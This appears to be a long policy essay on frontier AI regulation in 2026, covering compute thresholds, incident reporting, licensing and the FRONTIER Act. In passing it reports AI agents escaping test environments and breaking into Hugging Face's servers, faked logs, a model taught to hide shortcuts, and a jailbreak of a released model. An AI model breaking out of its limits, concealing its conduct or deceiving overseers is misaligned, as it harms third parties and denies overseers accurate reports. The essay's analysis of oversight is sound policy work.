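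Governor Newsom ordered the other review in September, after the breakouts, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). Its results came out on November 18. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) lists the main recommendations, which include wider incident reporting and independent testing through training, development and deployment. None sets a new compute threshold. The review does recommend baseline standards for all AI companies, which may well reflect a view that the present law covers too few developers. But its proposed remedy for the breakouts is mainly to require more information earlier.

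### OpenAI asks for an earlier start

OpenAI had asked for something similar on August 21. It wanted SB 53 to cover frontier models during training and evaluation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Developers would have to monitor these models for serious incidents and strengthen cybersecurity throughout development. OpenAI defined a serious incident as conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information.

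This definition would have covered the Hugging Face attack without requiring an injury. But it does require harm to a third party, so it would exclude a model that sabotaged its developer's own safety research or copied itself to another of the company's computers. People worried about misalignment would consider those among the most important events to report.

OpenAI has said that its own new protections cause "great cost and delays to frontier research" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California*). Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, accepts that the protections may be necessary but argues that the same requirements would protect OpenAI from smaller competitors that can't afford them. OpenAI made the same argument a year earlier, when it was asking for fewer state rules.

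California could avoid much of this problem by requiring continuous monitoring only from large developers, as it does with safety frameworks. But a start-up's agents can break into other companies too. A short report after a break-in takes little work, so the law could reasonably require one from every frontier developer.

OpenAI made its request in the last days of the legislative session, and in November wider reporting was still only a recommendation. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

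### Does European law reach a test before release?

In Europe, it is unclear whether the law applies to such tests. Article 2 of the AI Act excludes research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market. Constantin reported that some lawyers think this exempts the tests in which the agents broke out. The answer matters because the EU's Code of Practice makes some incidents reportable even if nobody has been hurt.

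The lawyers' case is strongest for the prototype, which OpenAI neither put on the market nor planned to. It is weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public was already using, although OpenAI could argue that a version with reduced refusals is a different model from the one it sells.

Article 2 also denies the exemption to testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as trying out a system for its intended purpose in order to gather data. The escape involved Hugging Face's real servers, but nobody planned it, so it does not fit that definition well.

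Other parts of the Act support starting duties earlier. The duty to notify the Commission can arise before training begins, and the preamble calls for safety measures throughout the model's life. It would be odd to require notice of a training run and then ignore everything that happened before release. Still, a duty to give notice doesn't by itself override an explicit exemption. The Act probably covers tests of models already on sale, while its application to purely internal prototypes will probably remain unsettled until the Commission or a court decides.

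If the exemption does cover prototypes, a developer could keep its most capable models outside the EU's safety duties for as long as it chose not to sell them. Yet a break-in does the same damage to the victim whether or not the company calls the work research. Legislators could close this gap by covering companies' tests of any model above the threshold while exempting university research, as New York does.

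### Periodic reports or reports at release

A report tied to release describes a particular product just before customers start using it. The company has a good reason to finish the report, because it can't legally launch the product without one. But this also gives the company an incentive to rush the assessment. According to Arnold and Llerena, METR and other evaluators argue that regular reports would remove that incentive and save time. Regular reports would also cover models that the company never releases.

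California already requires large developers to send the state periodic summaries of "any assessment" of the risk from internal use. The word "any" weakens this duty, because a company that makes no assessment has nothing to summarise. Arnold and Llerena warn that a reporting duty without minimum requirements for the assessment gives companies a reason to test less, or less thoroughly.

Suppose a test costs $1 million and has a one-in-five chance of finding a problem that the company would have to report, and that reporting it would lead to a delay costing $50 million. The expected cost of running the test is $11 million. If the law required the test but capped the fine for skipping it at $1 million, skipping it would still be $10 million cheaper. This calculation leaves out what an undiscovered fault might cost the company later, which gives a prudent company a reason to test anyway. A minimum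 testing standard therefore needs either much larger penalties or an outside evaluator who runs the tests whether the company wants them or not.

Companies may also learn not to disclose incidents voluntarily. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack without a clear legal duty to do so. In November, California's attorney general sued it for allegedly failing to secure and monitor its tests, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026). By then, OpenAI had acknowledged 79 other incidents in which it lost control of models or they gained access to outside networks. The suit may be justified, but a rival that searched its logs less carefully would have fewer incidents to disclose. If every large developer had to report on the same dates, after a required minimum search, the companies that looked hardest would stand out less. Arnold and Llerena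 suggest that laws could also let companies combine and anonymise some of their reports. That would work for minor faults, but a regulator who may need to intervene has to know which company had the problem.

Periodic reports are too slow for emergencies. If only quarterly reports had been required, the state would have heard about the July attack on Hugging Face at the end of September, 11 weeks after it finished, whereas OpenAI told the public in eight days. A report of the irregular activity OpenAI detected in May might have been more useful still. A rule requiring that report within 15 days would have alerted the state by mid-June, more than three weeks before the attack began. It is doubtful that anyone would have acted on it, though, because the emergency office has no power to inspect a developer.

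It would also have learned very little from the report. The state laws require little more than the date of an incident and a short summary. Arnold and Llerena list what a government would want to know, including how hard the test environment was to escape, what instructions and incentives the models had, how the models differed from the public versions, and how long the company took to notice. They suggest a brief notice at first, so that staff can deal with the emergency, and a full account afterwards.

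Voluntary inquiries leave some of these questions out. METR and Redwood examined only the 18 days from June 26 to July 13, and agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of its security failures or how well it responded. The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reports that METR's part of the work used about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI. METR also used a model from the same family as one of the attackers. The faked logs might never have come to light without the two groups' findings, but a legal duty to cooperate would let investigators examine the company's conduct as well as its models' behaviour.

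A bill that state senator Josh Becker introduced on December 7 would make leading developers wait before using a new model internally to train others, according to Focal News. The wait would give evaluators time to examine the model before it could influence its successors, which a report at release can't do. Developers would also have to publish monthly reports on their most advanced models, including how much computing power they devote to safety, and independent evaluators would verify the reports. Becker said the bill would apply to the five fastest-moving labs, which he did not name, and that the cost of independent evaluation was still unknown.

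## Does one compute number suit both concerns?

Even a well-timed duty has no effect on a model the law doesn't cover. People who want to change today's thresholds disagree about whether to raise or lower them. In 2025, Erben and colleagues recommended raising the European threshold from 10^25 operations to 10^26. Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended lowering the American one from 10^26 to 10^25.

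Misuse and misalignment may call for different numbers. Training a model that could help someone build a weapon takes less compute every year, so a threshold meant to catch such models has to keep falling. Someone who worries mainly about losing control of the most capable systems could let the threshold rise as those systems use more compute. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an article from autumn 2024, left open whether thresholds should rise or fall in the long run.

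### How quickly an ability gets cheaper

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects of better algorithms and cheaper chips. The access effect is that more developers can afford to train a model of a given ability. The performance effect is that each developer gets a better model for the same money. The biggest spenders therefore tend to stay ahead, while smaller ones build what the leaders built a few years earlier.

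If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of r each year, then after t years:

compute needed = compute needed today ÷ r^t

*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the requirement had halved about every eight months, which makes r about 2.8. A newer but much rougher figure comes from Vladimir Nesov, who guessed in a comment on the LessWrong forum thread *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) that Anthropic's Fable 5 took about 3 × 10^26 operations and that newer training methods get about three times as much out of each operation. If both guesses are right, a developer using the newer methods could match Fable 5 with about 10^26 operations.

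At a threefold fall each year, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today will take 3.3 × 10^25 in a year and 10^25 in about 2.1 years. The result depends heavily on the rate:

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Time to go from 10^26 to 10^25 | Compute needed after five years |
|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 3.3 years | 3.1 × 10^24 |
| Threefold | 2.1 years | 4.1 × 10^23 |
| Fivefold | 1.4 years | 3.2 × 10^22 |
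| Tenfold | 1 year | 10^21 |

Cutting the threshold every year, as the ability takes less compute to reach, can delay its spread by a few years at most. At the rental rate that Heim and Koessler used in 2024, 4.1 × 10^23 operations would cost less than $300,000, which a university department or a well-funded criminal group could pay. A threshold that low would cover a great many harmless models, and the people most likely to misuse a dangerous one wouldn't submit the required forms.

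This weakens the case for giving misuse a separate threshold that keeps falling. Pilz, Heim and Brown conclude that the developers that spend the most will usually discover dangerous abilities first, so it is especially important that they test their models and share what they find. Governments can then prepare defences before those abilities spread. A high threshold is useful for this purpose even if misuse is the only concern.

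The argument also has a weakness when applied to misalignment. Training a model that can deceive an overseer or break out of a test environment presumably gets cheaper too. In 2029, a small company might be able to train a model that can do what OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face, with far fewer people watching it. Defenders may have better tools by then, but those tools would also help against human attackers.

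The two concerns still differ in how many developers they involve. A single careless developer can make an ability available to everyone who wants to misuse it, so the risk of misuse depends heavily on how many developers have that ability. The worst loss-of-control scenarios mostly involve systems more capable than any before them, which only a few companies can build.

### A threshold that follows the largest model

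Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, examined what they call frontier-connected thresholds. Under one version, a rule covers every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far. If the largest run took 10^27 operations, the threshold would be 10^26. If someone then completed a run of 5 × 10^27, the threshold would rise to 5 × 10^26.

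Such a rule is attractive because it would keep the workload steady. Kumar and Manning's median forecast was that it would cover 14 to 16 new models each year from 2025 to 2028, while the number passing any fixed threshold would grow every year.

The drawback is that a model can leave the regime without getting any safer. In the example, a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations would be covered until a rival finished the larger run and exempt afterwards. If the model could help someone make a biological weapon while it was covered, it could still do so once it was exempt. A regulator could let the threshold rise only for new models, but a new model of the same ability would then be exempt. Developers would also find it hard to plan, because the threshold would depend on figures that their competitors keep secret.

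Someone concerned about misalignment might accept these drawbacks to focus on the most capable systems, provided that the largest training runs produce them. In 2024, Transformer could reasonably write that the largest runs always had.

### What Anthropic disclosed in December 2026

On December 4, 2026, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that outsiders generally overestimate how much compute the company uses. He said that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier of AI capabilities, and that some took considerably less. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report on the statement, adds that McCandlish credits algorithms for much of the recent improvement and expects progress to speed up as AI does more of the research on them. According to backslashN, McCandlish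 also confirmed that the figures include the compute used for reinforcement learning, a later stage of training.

Willison (2025) recorded in March that Anthropic itself expected future models to be much bigger than Claude Sonnet 3.7, which the company did not consider a 10^26 model and said had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. The Carnegie Endowment came closer to what happened when it warned in October that efficiency gains could produce more capable and riskier models below 10^26.

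McCandlish said "most", not all. In backslashN's thread, Nesov argues that the statement is consistent with Mythos and Fable having used more than 10^26, and probably Opus 5.5 too. If so, Anthropic is still a frontier developer under California law. But California requires a transparency report only for a new model that is itself above the threshold, so Anthropic could lawfully have released its models below the threshold without one. Anthropic publishes system cards anyway, but a less forthcoming company could skip the report for such models.

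The disclosure weakens the case for a moving threshold more than the case for a fixed one. If the largest run is now around 10^27, a rule covering everything within a factor of ten of it would start at 10^26 and miss most of the year's Claude models. The threshold would rise while some of the models it was meant to cover stayed below it. A moving compute threshold would then serve neither concern well.

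McCandlish also blamed reliance on the 10^26 threshold for leaving the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. The state's emergency office instead cited the seriousness of the incident, so lowering the threshold to 10^25 would not by itself have made the attack reportable. But the disclosure that Anthropic reached the frontier with less than 10^26 makes it less safe to assume that OpenAI's models were above that threshold.

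### The dispute over 10^25

McCandlish described 10^26 as a starting point that Anthropic accepted when it supported SB 53. The company now wants a threshold of 10^25, combined with a test of revenue or research spending so that the rule covers only large developers. He expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because he believes Anthropic trains more efficiently and so has more models between the two thresholds.

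David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, objected after an Anthropic draft bill began to circulate in Congress. In an October 17 post, quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he accepted that some of the ideas could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies, but predicted that the bill would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley". On November 30 he argued that smaller firms would struggle with costs that richer laboratories could easily absorb, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). The article puts leading models at about 10^27 FLOPs, a hundred times the proposed threshold.

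McCandlish's figures, published four days later, weaken the second point. If some frontier models took less than 10^26 operations, they exceeded 10^25 by a factor of less than ten. A threshold should be compared with the least compute that produces a dangerous model, and the size of the largest run is a poor guide to that.

The point about cost is stronger, but it depends on the size test. A start-up could reach 10^25 by renting about $7 million worth of chips at the 2024 rate, but a size test would exempt most start-ups. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a statement by Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, describing the draft as a translation of the company's published framework into legislative language. That framework includes the size test, so the bill should initially cover fewer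 companies than the compute threshold alone would.

Sacks's point about what will happen "eventually" is harder to answer. As chips get cheaper and companies routinely train larger models, almost any big technology firm may pass 10^25, even if it only wants a model to answer customers' questions. Coverage would then depend almost entirely on the size test. Fixed costs also take a larger share of revenue from the smaller companies that are covered. A compliance programme costing $5 million a year would take 0.8% of the revenue of a firm earning $600 million, but 0.01% of the revenue of one earning $50 billion. Anthropic could have more of its models regulated and still gain an advantage over the smaller firm.

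These are reasons to keep the duties at 10^25 light, and to drop them for a model that tests show to be harmless. They are weaker reasons to keep the threshold at 10^26, which already misses some models that everyone in the debate says they want to cover. Even a 10^25 threshold would become outdated. If a model at today's frontier took 8 × 10^25 operations, and the compute needed to match it falls threefold a year, another developer could match it with less than 10^25 in about 1.9 years.

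### What happened to the forecasts

In their April 2025 forecast, Kumar and Manning projected that the compute used for AI would grow about 4.1-fold a year. They assumed that 40% of it would go to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% after that. They then divided that training compute among models of different sizes according to the pattern from 2017 to 2023. In 2023, about 90% of training compute went to models within a factor of ten of the largest.

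| Threshold | Released models above it, April 2025 | Median forecast for the end of 2028 | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | About 30 | 165 | 103 to 306 |
| 10^26 | 2 | 81 | 45 to 148 |

The number of models that a particular law would cover may differ from these counts. Some models will be available only in China, for example, and companies that modify someone else's model may acquire duties of their own.

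The number of models above 10^25 has grown roughly as forecast. Epoch had found 33 by about the middle of 2025, and Bertuzzi reported in April 2026 that tens more might cross within months. The forecast for 10^26 looks less reliable. In October 2025, the Carnegie Endowment knew of only a few models above that threshold, though it expected other major laboratories to get there soon. Most of the models Anthropic released in 2026 were below the threshold. If other companies have become similarly efficient, the number in 2028 could fall short of the forecast 81. It could also jump, since Nesov guesses that Anthropic's next large model will take about 1.5 × 10^27 operations.

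The forecast may be more useful for estimating how many staff a regulator needs than for judging danger. Kumar and Manning extrapolated how much compute developers would use, not what the resulting models would be able to do. If few models exceed 10^26 operations in 2028, that might mean that developers had slowed down, or that they no longer needed so much compute.

### Ways round the number

Distillation from a larger model, like efficient training, can keep a capable model below a threshold. Suppose a model with 100 billion parameters learns from 5 trillion tokens of a larger model's output. By the usual formula, its training takes 3 × 10^24 operations, well below even the European threshold. If the larger model has a trillion active parameters, generating those tokens took another 10^25. The EU counts those operations too, so the total is 1.3 × 10^25 and the small model is above the threshold.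 It would stay below under a rule that counted only its own training. If the larger model belongs to a rival, the developer may not know its size, which it needs to calculate the total.

A smaller model distilled from a larger one may pick up its hacking skills and its bad habits, such as hiding a shortcut. Anyone who estimated either risk from the smaller model's training compute would miss most of the work that went into it, because that work was done in training the larger model.

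Developers can also reuse a model by training it further. Since the American state laws count later training, a company can't avoid them by splitting one long run into short ones. A base model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations crosses 10^26 once its developer adds more than 10^25.

The right rule for small changes by somebody else is less obvious. SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have treated a fine-tuned version of a covered model as a new covered model only if the fine-tuning exceeded a set amount of compute and cost more than $10 million, according to the text in Emerging Technology Observatory's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*. Those limits were a sensible way to keep hobbyists out. But changing what a model tends to do can take little compute. Removing a model's refusals costs far less than $10 million, and the Google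 training run in which a misplaced penalty taught a model to conceal its shortcuts was also small.

Cost tests also loosen as chips get cheaper, because the same budget buys more compute, even as the amount needed for a dangerous ability falls. At Heim and Koessler's rate, $10 million buys about 1.4 × 10^25 operations. If the price of computation halves, it buys twice as many.

Finally, users can get more out of a finished model by giving it more compute when they run it. Suppose a model writes a working exploit in one attempt out of ten, and a program can check whether each attempt works. With 20 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 88%. Repeated attempts help a hacker more than they help somebody trying to grow a virus, who can't test 20 answers in a few minutes. The amount of use also matters for misalignment, because a company that runs a million sessions gives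 its model a thousand times as many chances to misbehave as one that runs a thousand, even though the training compute is the same.

Transformer suggested that a threshold could also count the compute used at run time. That would be difficult, because the developer would have to predict what its customers will do, and a model could cross the threshold just by becoming popular.

### Measuring the model

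When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he asked whether the law should look at a system's actual risks regardless of its cost and compute. For misuse, a capability threshold matches the danger most closely. A model that can guide a beginner through making a pathogen is dangerous whether it was trained with 10^24 operations or 10^27, and a capability threshold still covers it when training takes less compute.

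A capability threshold can also be used to decide which models need an alignment audit, such as those able to hide their actions, break through security or work alone for long periods. The threshold wouldn't show whether a model was misaligned, but the audit would test for that.

Tests still can't replace compute as the first step, because they come too late for some duties and a developer can train its model to fail them. Transformer adds that testing every new model would ruin many start-ups and waste effort on thousands of models with no dangerous abilities. LawAI, a legal research group that commented on California's draft policy report in 2025, recommended using compute and tests together.

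Pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before it learns to be an assistant, is a possible compromise. It falls when developers find better algorithms as well as when they add compute, so a limit based on loss could catch an efficient model that a compute threshold misses. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has suggested using it to set limits on how fast laboratories advance. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes the idea but points out that the measure does not account for reinforcement learning, which teaches models skills such as writing code and solving scientific problems. Two models with the same loss could differ greatly in how well they hack or how readily they deceive. A regulator would also have to test all models on the same text.

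### Regulating the company

Another approach is to identify the companies working at the frontier and cover everything they build. This suits the misalignment concern best, because the rules would cover internal prototypes, models trained with surprisingly little compute and experiments that change a model's tendencies, without anyone having to count operations first. They would also cover company-wide matters, such as how many agents the company runs and who monitors them.

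Choosing what to measure is difficult. The California Attorney General's *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, a ballot initiative proposed in 2025, lists six indicators: a valuation above $10 billion, more than $1 billion raised for AI development, more than $500 million a year in AI research spending, more than $500 million a year in revenue from AI products, training above 10^26 operations, and more than 500 AI staff. It adds a separate requirement about the capability of the company's systems. Research spending is probably the best financial measure, because a laboratory can build dangerous models for years before it has much to sell. The number of staff will become a worse measure if AI agents take over more of the work.

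When the concern is misuse, a test based on the company has the same flaw as California's revenue test, because it exempts small firms however weak their safeguards are. The Carnegie Endowment noted that DeepSeek's models were below California's threshold in 2025, although US government testers had found them far easier to hijack and jailbreak than comparable American models.

| Rule for deciding who is covered | Effect of more efficient training | Best suited to |
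|---|---|---|
| Fixed compute threshold | Models of a given ability drop out of scope | Noticing an ability when it first appears |
| Compute threshold lowered regularly | Keeps catching that ability, along with more harmless models | Slowing the spread of misuse |
| Threshold tied to the largest run | Efficient frontier models can be missed | Misalignment, if the largest models are also the most capable |
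| Capability threshold | None, if the tests are good | Misuse, and choosing which models to audit |
| Company's size or spending | Little, for companies already covered | Misalignment, especially in internal use |

These rules work better together than alone. A compute threshold of 10^25 could require a short notice from everyone above it. Research spending could determine which companies must open their internal work to evaluators, and capability tests could determine which models need strong safeguards, whoever trained them. People with different concerns could then accept the same compute threshold, because much less would depend on it.

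The EU can already make exceptions for models above or below its compute threshold, but California can't. If tests showed that a Claude model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations was the most dangerous in the world, California would have to change its law before it could treat the model as a frontier model.

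## Should a developer need permission to go on?

None of the five threshold laws requires a developer to ask permission to continue, and the three American ones give no official the power to stop a dangerous model. People who want governments to have more authority often call for licensing, a word that covers four different powers.

| Power | When the government decides | Who has to make the case |
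|---|---|---|
| Licence before training | Before the model exists | The developer, that its security and plans are good enough |
| Approval before release | When the model is finished | The developer, that the model is safe enough |
| Power to block | When evidence suggests that a particular model is dangerous | The government, that the danger justifies a stop |
| Licensing of evaluators | Before an evaluator starts work | The evaluator, that it is competent and independent |

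The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is poor. If nobody can tell whether a finished model is safe, it stays off the market when officials must approve it first, but goes on sale when they only have the power to block it. A licence to train can't depend on how the model behaves, because the model doesn't exist yet. Officials could assess only the company, for example whether it can protect the weights, contain agents during training and halt a run that goes wrong.

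### From licences to voluntary review

Calls for licensing came before the first compute threshold. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested to a US Senate committee that a new agency should license AI work above a certain scale of capability and be able to revoke licences. Two months later Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), proposed safety standards for frontier models, registration and reporting so that governments could see what developers were doing, and enforcement, possibly including licences. Licensing of that kind requires standards for the licensing office to apply.

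The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, a US Senate bill that lapsed, would have created an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department to oversee frontier models. A 2025 bill would require the Energy Department to test models above 10^26 operations, including for loss of control and "scheming behavior", according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. No such duty is in force.

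President Trump chose a voluntary review instead. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the executive order he signed on June 2, has the National Security Agency use classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models the review covers. Developers may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

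This review does not consider compute, biological weapons or loss of control, so it would not cover a model that deceived its overseers but was a poor hacker. The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing. But *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, points out that the scheme, though voluntary in form, builds much of the machinery for government review before release.

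The White House finalised the details of its testing framework in August but had still not published them in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). By October, Conner (2026) was calling the result a "de facto" licensing system in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI*. Outsiders could not tell which models it covered, who had access to the rules, or whether a developer could still share its models with foreign governments. The review is voluntary, but a company may hesitate to decline it after what happened to Anthropic in June.

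### How the government blocked Fable 5

Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department responded to the jailbreak of Fable 5 with the export controls that took the model offline until July 1. The controls also covered Mythos 5, and access to the two models returned gradually, according to ChinaTechNews' *White House to host meeting on new AI review regime* (2026).

No compute threshold was involved, and the government published no standard for how serious a jailbreak has to be. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) calls this a de facto licensing regime based on legal powers that nobody designed for frontier AI. Whether or not the danger justified the decision, he objects that the government was caught by surprise and offered "no due process for the affected company".

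The block was aimed at foreign users but also shut out Americans, presumably including the trusted partners who were using Mythos 5 for defence. A law that let officials restrict one use or one group of users, after hearing what the company could enforce, might have done less damage.

The government blocked the model in June even though it had no law for doing so. Those who oppose any power to block a model might take the episode as a warning, but if the law doesn't provide a limited power with a hearing, the government may realistically improvise one without a hearing.

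### What OpenAI and Anthropic propose

OpenAI no longer asks for the revocable licence that Altman described in 2023. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) reproduces and annotates the blueprint for a federal law that OpenAI published in June. Under the blueprint, developers would have to submit the most capable models to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing centre in the Commerce Department, for evaluation before public release. CAISI would examine a model's abilities and safeguards and recommend changes, but could not "approve or block deployments". The developer would publish the findings and its response to them. If CAISI missed a deadline set in law, the developer could release the model without penalty.

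This last rule weakens the duty most when the evaluators are overloaded. If CAISI had enough staff to evaluate ten models a year properly and companies submitted 20, companies could release half of them without a finished evaluation. Khan suggests a short extension instead of automatic permission. She thinks publicity and legal liability would be workable for most of what the blueprint covers, but she objects to relying on them for catastrophes, because a lawsuit afterwards would not undo the harm.

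Anthropic wants governments to be able to stop a release. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* argues that transparency alone is no longer enough, because one of Anthropic's models found thousands of serious software flaws this year. The company's Advanced AI Framework covers four risks: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. Under the framework, a covered developer would have to start using an independent evaluator within six months of the law's enactment. The evaluator would see unredacted risk reports and the company's most capable models, and would publish a review that includes any disagreement about the level of risk.

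Anthropic offers several options for what should follow. Under one of them, an agency could act in four situations:

- the developer has not completed or published the required reports and evaluations;
- the evaluator was not qualified or not disinterested;
- the evaluator had too little time or access;
- the developer's assessment or the evaluator's found a significant risk of catastrophe, even with the safeguards in place.

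The agency could then seek fines, bar the developer from deploying further models until it fixed the problems or, in extreme cases, restrict models already in use. This partly resembles a licence because, although the developer doesn't need anyone's approval, it must complete a serious evaluation, and failing to do so is enough reason for a ban.

One of Anthropic's suggested limits would prevent the agency from acting on its own view of the risk. That would make political abuse harder, but an evaluator that wrongly cleared a model could leave the agency with no grounds to intervene. The rule would also give developers a reason to understate risks in their reports, since honestly describing a significant risk could lead to a ban on their model.

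Both documents are still only proposals, although Anthropic has turned its framework into a draft bill.

### Three tiers and an emergency power

The most detailed design is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the US House of Representatives on July 23. Their June discussion draft relied on private audits and gave no federal agency a veto over release, as Zweifel-Keegan explains in *A view from DC*. The bill adds a power to stop a model in an emergency. The Fable 5 block and the attack on Hugging Face happened between the two versions.

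| Tier | Size test, over the past 36 months | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | None, only a model above 10^26 operations | Transparency reports; incident reports within 72 hours |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion | Safety framework; yearly compliance audit; registration; summaries of risks from internal use |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion | Continuing assessment by a licensed evaluator |

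The bill would close some gaps in California's law. A developer would have to report a loss of control or a theft of weights even if nobody was hurt. That requirement would probably have covered the Hugging Face attack if one of the models was above the threshold. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would also set minimum requirements for safety frameworks. California sets no such minimums, and Bullock notes that xAI complies there with a framework that gives only a cursory description of its practices.

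Policy Gradients' *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* explains that the yearly audit for large developers checks only whether they follow their own frameworks. A very large developer's licensed evaluator must judge whether the company's precautions are adequate for both internal use and release. The evaluator reports at least every six months and can demand unredacted records and access to staff and systems.

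The FRONTIER Act defines adequate precautions as those that make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model brings $50 billion in benefits a year and a catastrophe would cost $5 trillion. The model passes if the yearly chance of catastrophe is below 1%, so an evaluator must be able to tell a chance of 0.1% from one of 3%. Doing this for misuse would take a lot of guesswork about how many people would try to cause a catastrophe, and nobody has a method that can do it for misalignment.

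If the evaluator finds the precautions inadequate, the developer has 14 days to describe what it will do about them, and the evaluator has another week to say whether that is enough. The bill penalises a developer that fails to hire an evaluator, cooperate with it or publish its findings, but not one that fails to fix the problem. The Under Secretary must write rules on when corrective action is mandatory, but it is unclear whether these would bind developers or only evaluators.

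#### What the emergency power could do

Section 8 goes further and would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A licensed evaluator that finds such a risk would have to refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary could act against a frontier developer of any size, but smaller developers would have no licensed evaluator to report such a risk.

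The Secretary can start with a provisional order, which lasts up to 45 days and needs only a preliminary determination. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too urgent. It then has ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary has 30 days from that request to hold the hearing and rule. At the hearing, the government must show that adequate evidence supports the order. A final order needs a written finding, lasts 90 days and can be renewed only on a fresh finding. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and doing so wilfully could lead to up to ten years in prison.

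These protections are much better than those Anthropic had in June, but no court could review a provisional order until the Secretary had issued a final one, except on constitutional claims. The government kept Fable 5 offline for 19 days. Under Section 8 it could keep a model offline for 45 days and then let the order lapse, and a judge could review that order only on constitutional grounds.

Covering internal use is valuable to anyone worried about misalignment, because it would let the government stop a prototype like the one that attacked Hugging Face. An order would also cover versions that the developer later fine-tuned and new models that it trained largely on the suspended model's outputs, so a company could not escape the order by copying dangerous tendencies into a model with a new name.

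But the Secretary would need to show more than a loss of control. The bill defines catastrophic risk with the same casualty and damage figures as California's law, and the Hugging Face attack fell far short of them, so the Secretary would have to show that something much worse was imminent.

Section 8 also applies only above 10^26 operations. Anthropic says most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took less than that, so the Secretary could not have used this power against them. The Under Secretary could raise the threshold but not lower it, which is the opposite of what is needed if dangerous models need less compute every year.

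The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026) describes Section 8 as the only way any federal official could restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. The clause binds even the president. A future administration might still avoid this limit by giving a different reason, such as a foreign rival's access to hacking tools, or by acting against a model below the threshold. The bill would therefore make another Fable 5 order harder to justify but might not prevent one.

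LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows the bill with the House Energy and Commerce Committee. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in early January, it will have to be reintroduced. The sponsors also want it to displace the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois. That provision has no delayed start, but large developers would have a year to publish federal frameworks and the Commerce Department would have 180 days to set up incident reporting. State duties could therefore disappear before the federal ones work, a danger Khan also warns of in OpenAI's blueprint.

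### What could an applicant prove?

A licence seems to suit misuse better than misalignment. For example, an office could give ten specialists two weeks and an ordinary customer's access to the model, and grant a licence only if they failed to get useful help with any weapon on a list. A developer that failed the test could strengthen its classifiers and apply again. The Fable 5 episode roughly followed this pattern, although nobody had told Anthropic the standard in advance.

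Even for misuse, officials would still have to write the standard. They would need to decide how much effort an attacker should have to make, and whether to count help that other models already give. The FRONTIER Act counts help with a weapon only if it is "not publicly available", so at a hearing Anthropic could have relied on its finding that weaker models identified the same flaws. Approval would also have to lapse when someone found a serious new jailbreak, because the model might no longer meet the standard. These choices are difficult, but they concern things that testers can observe.

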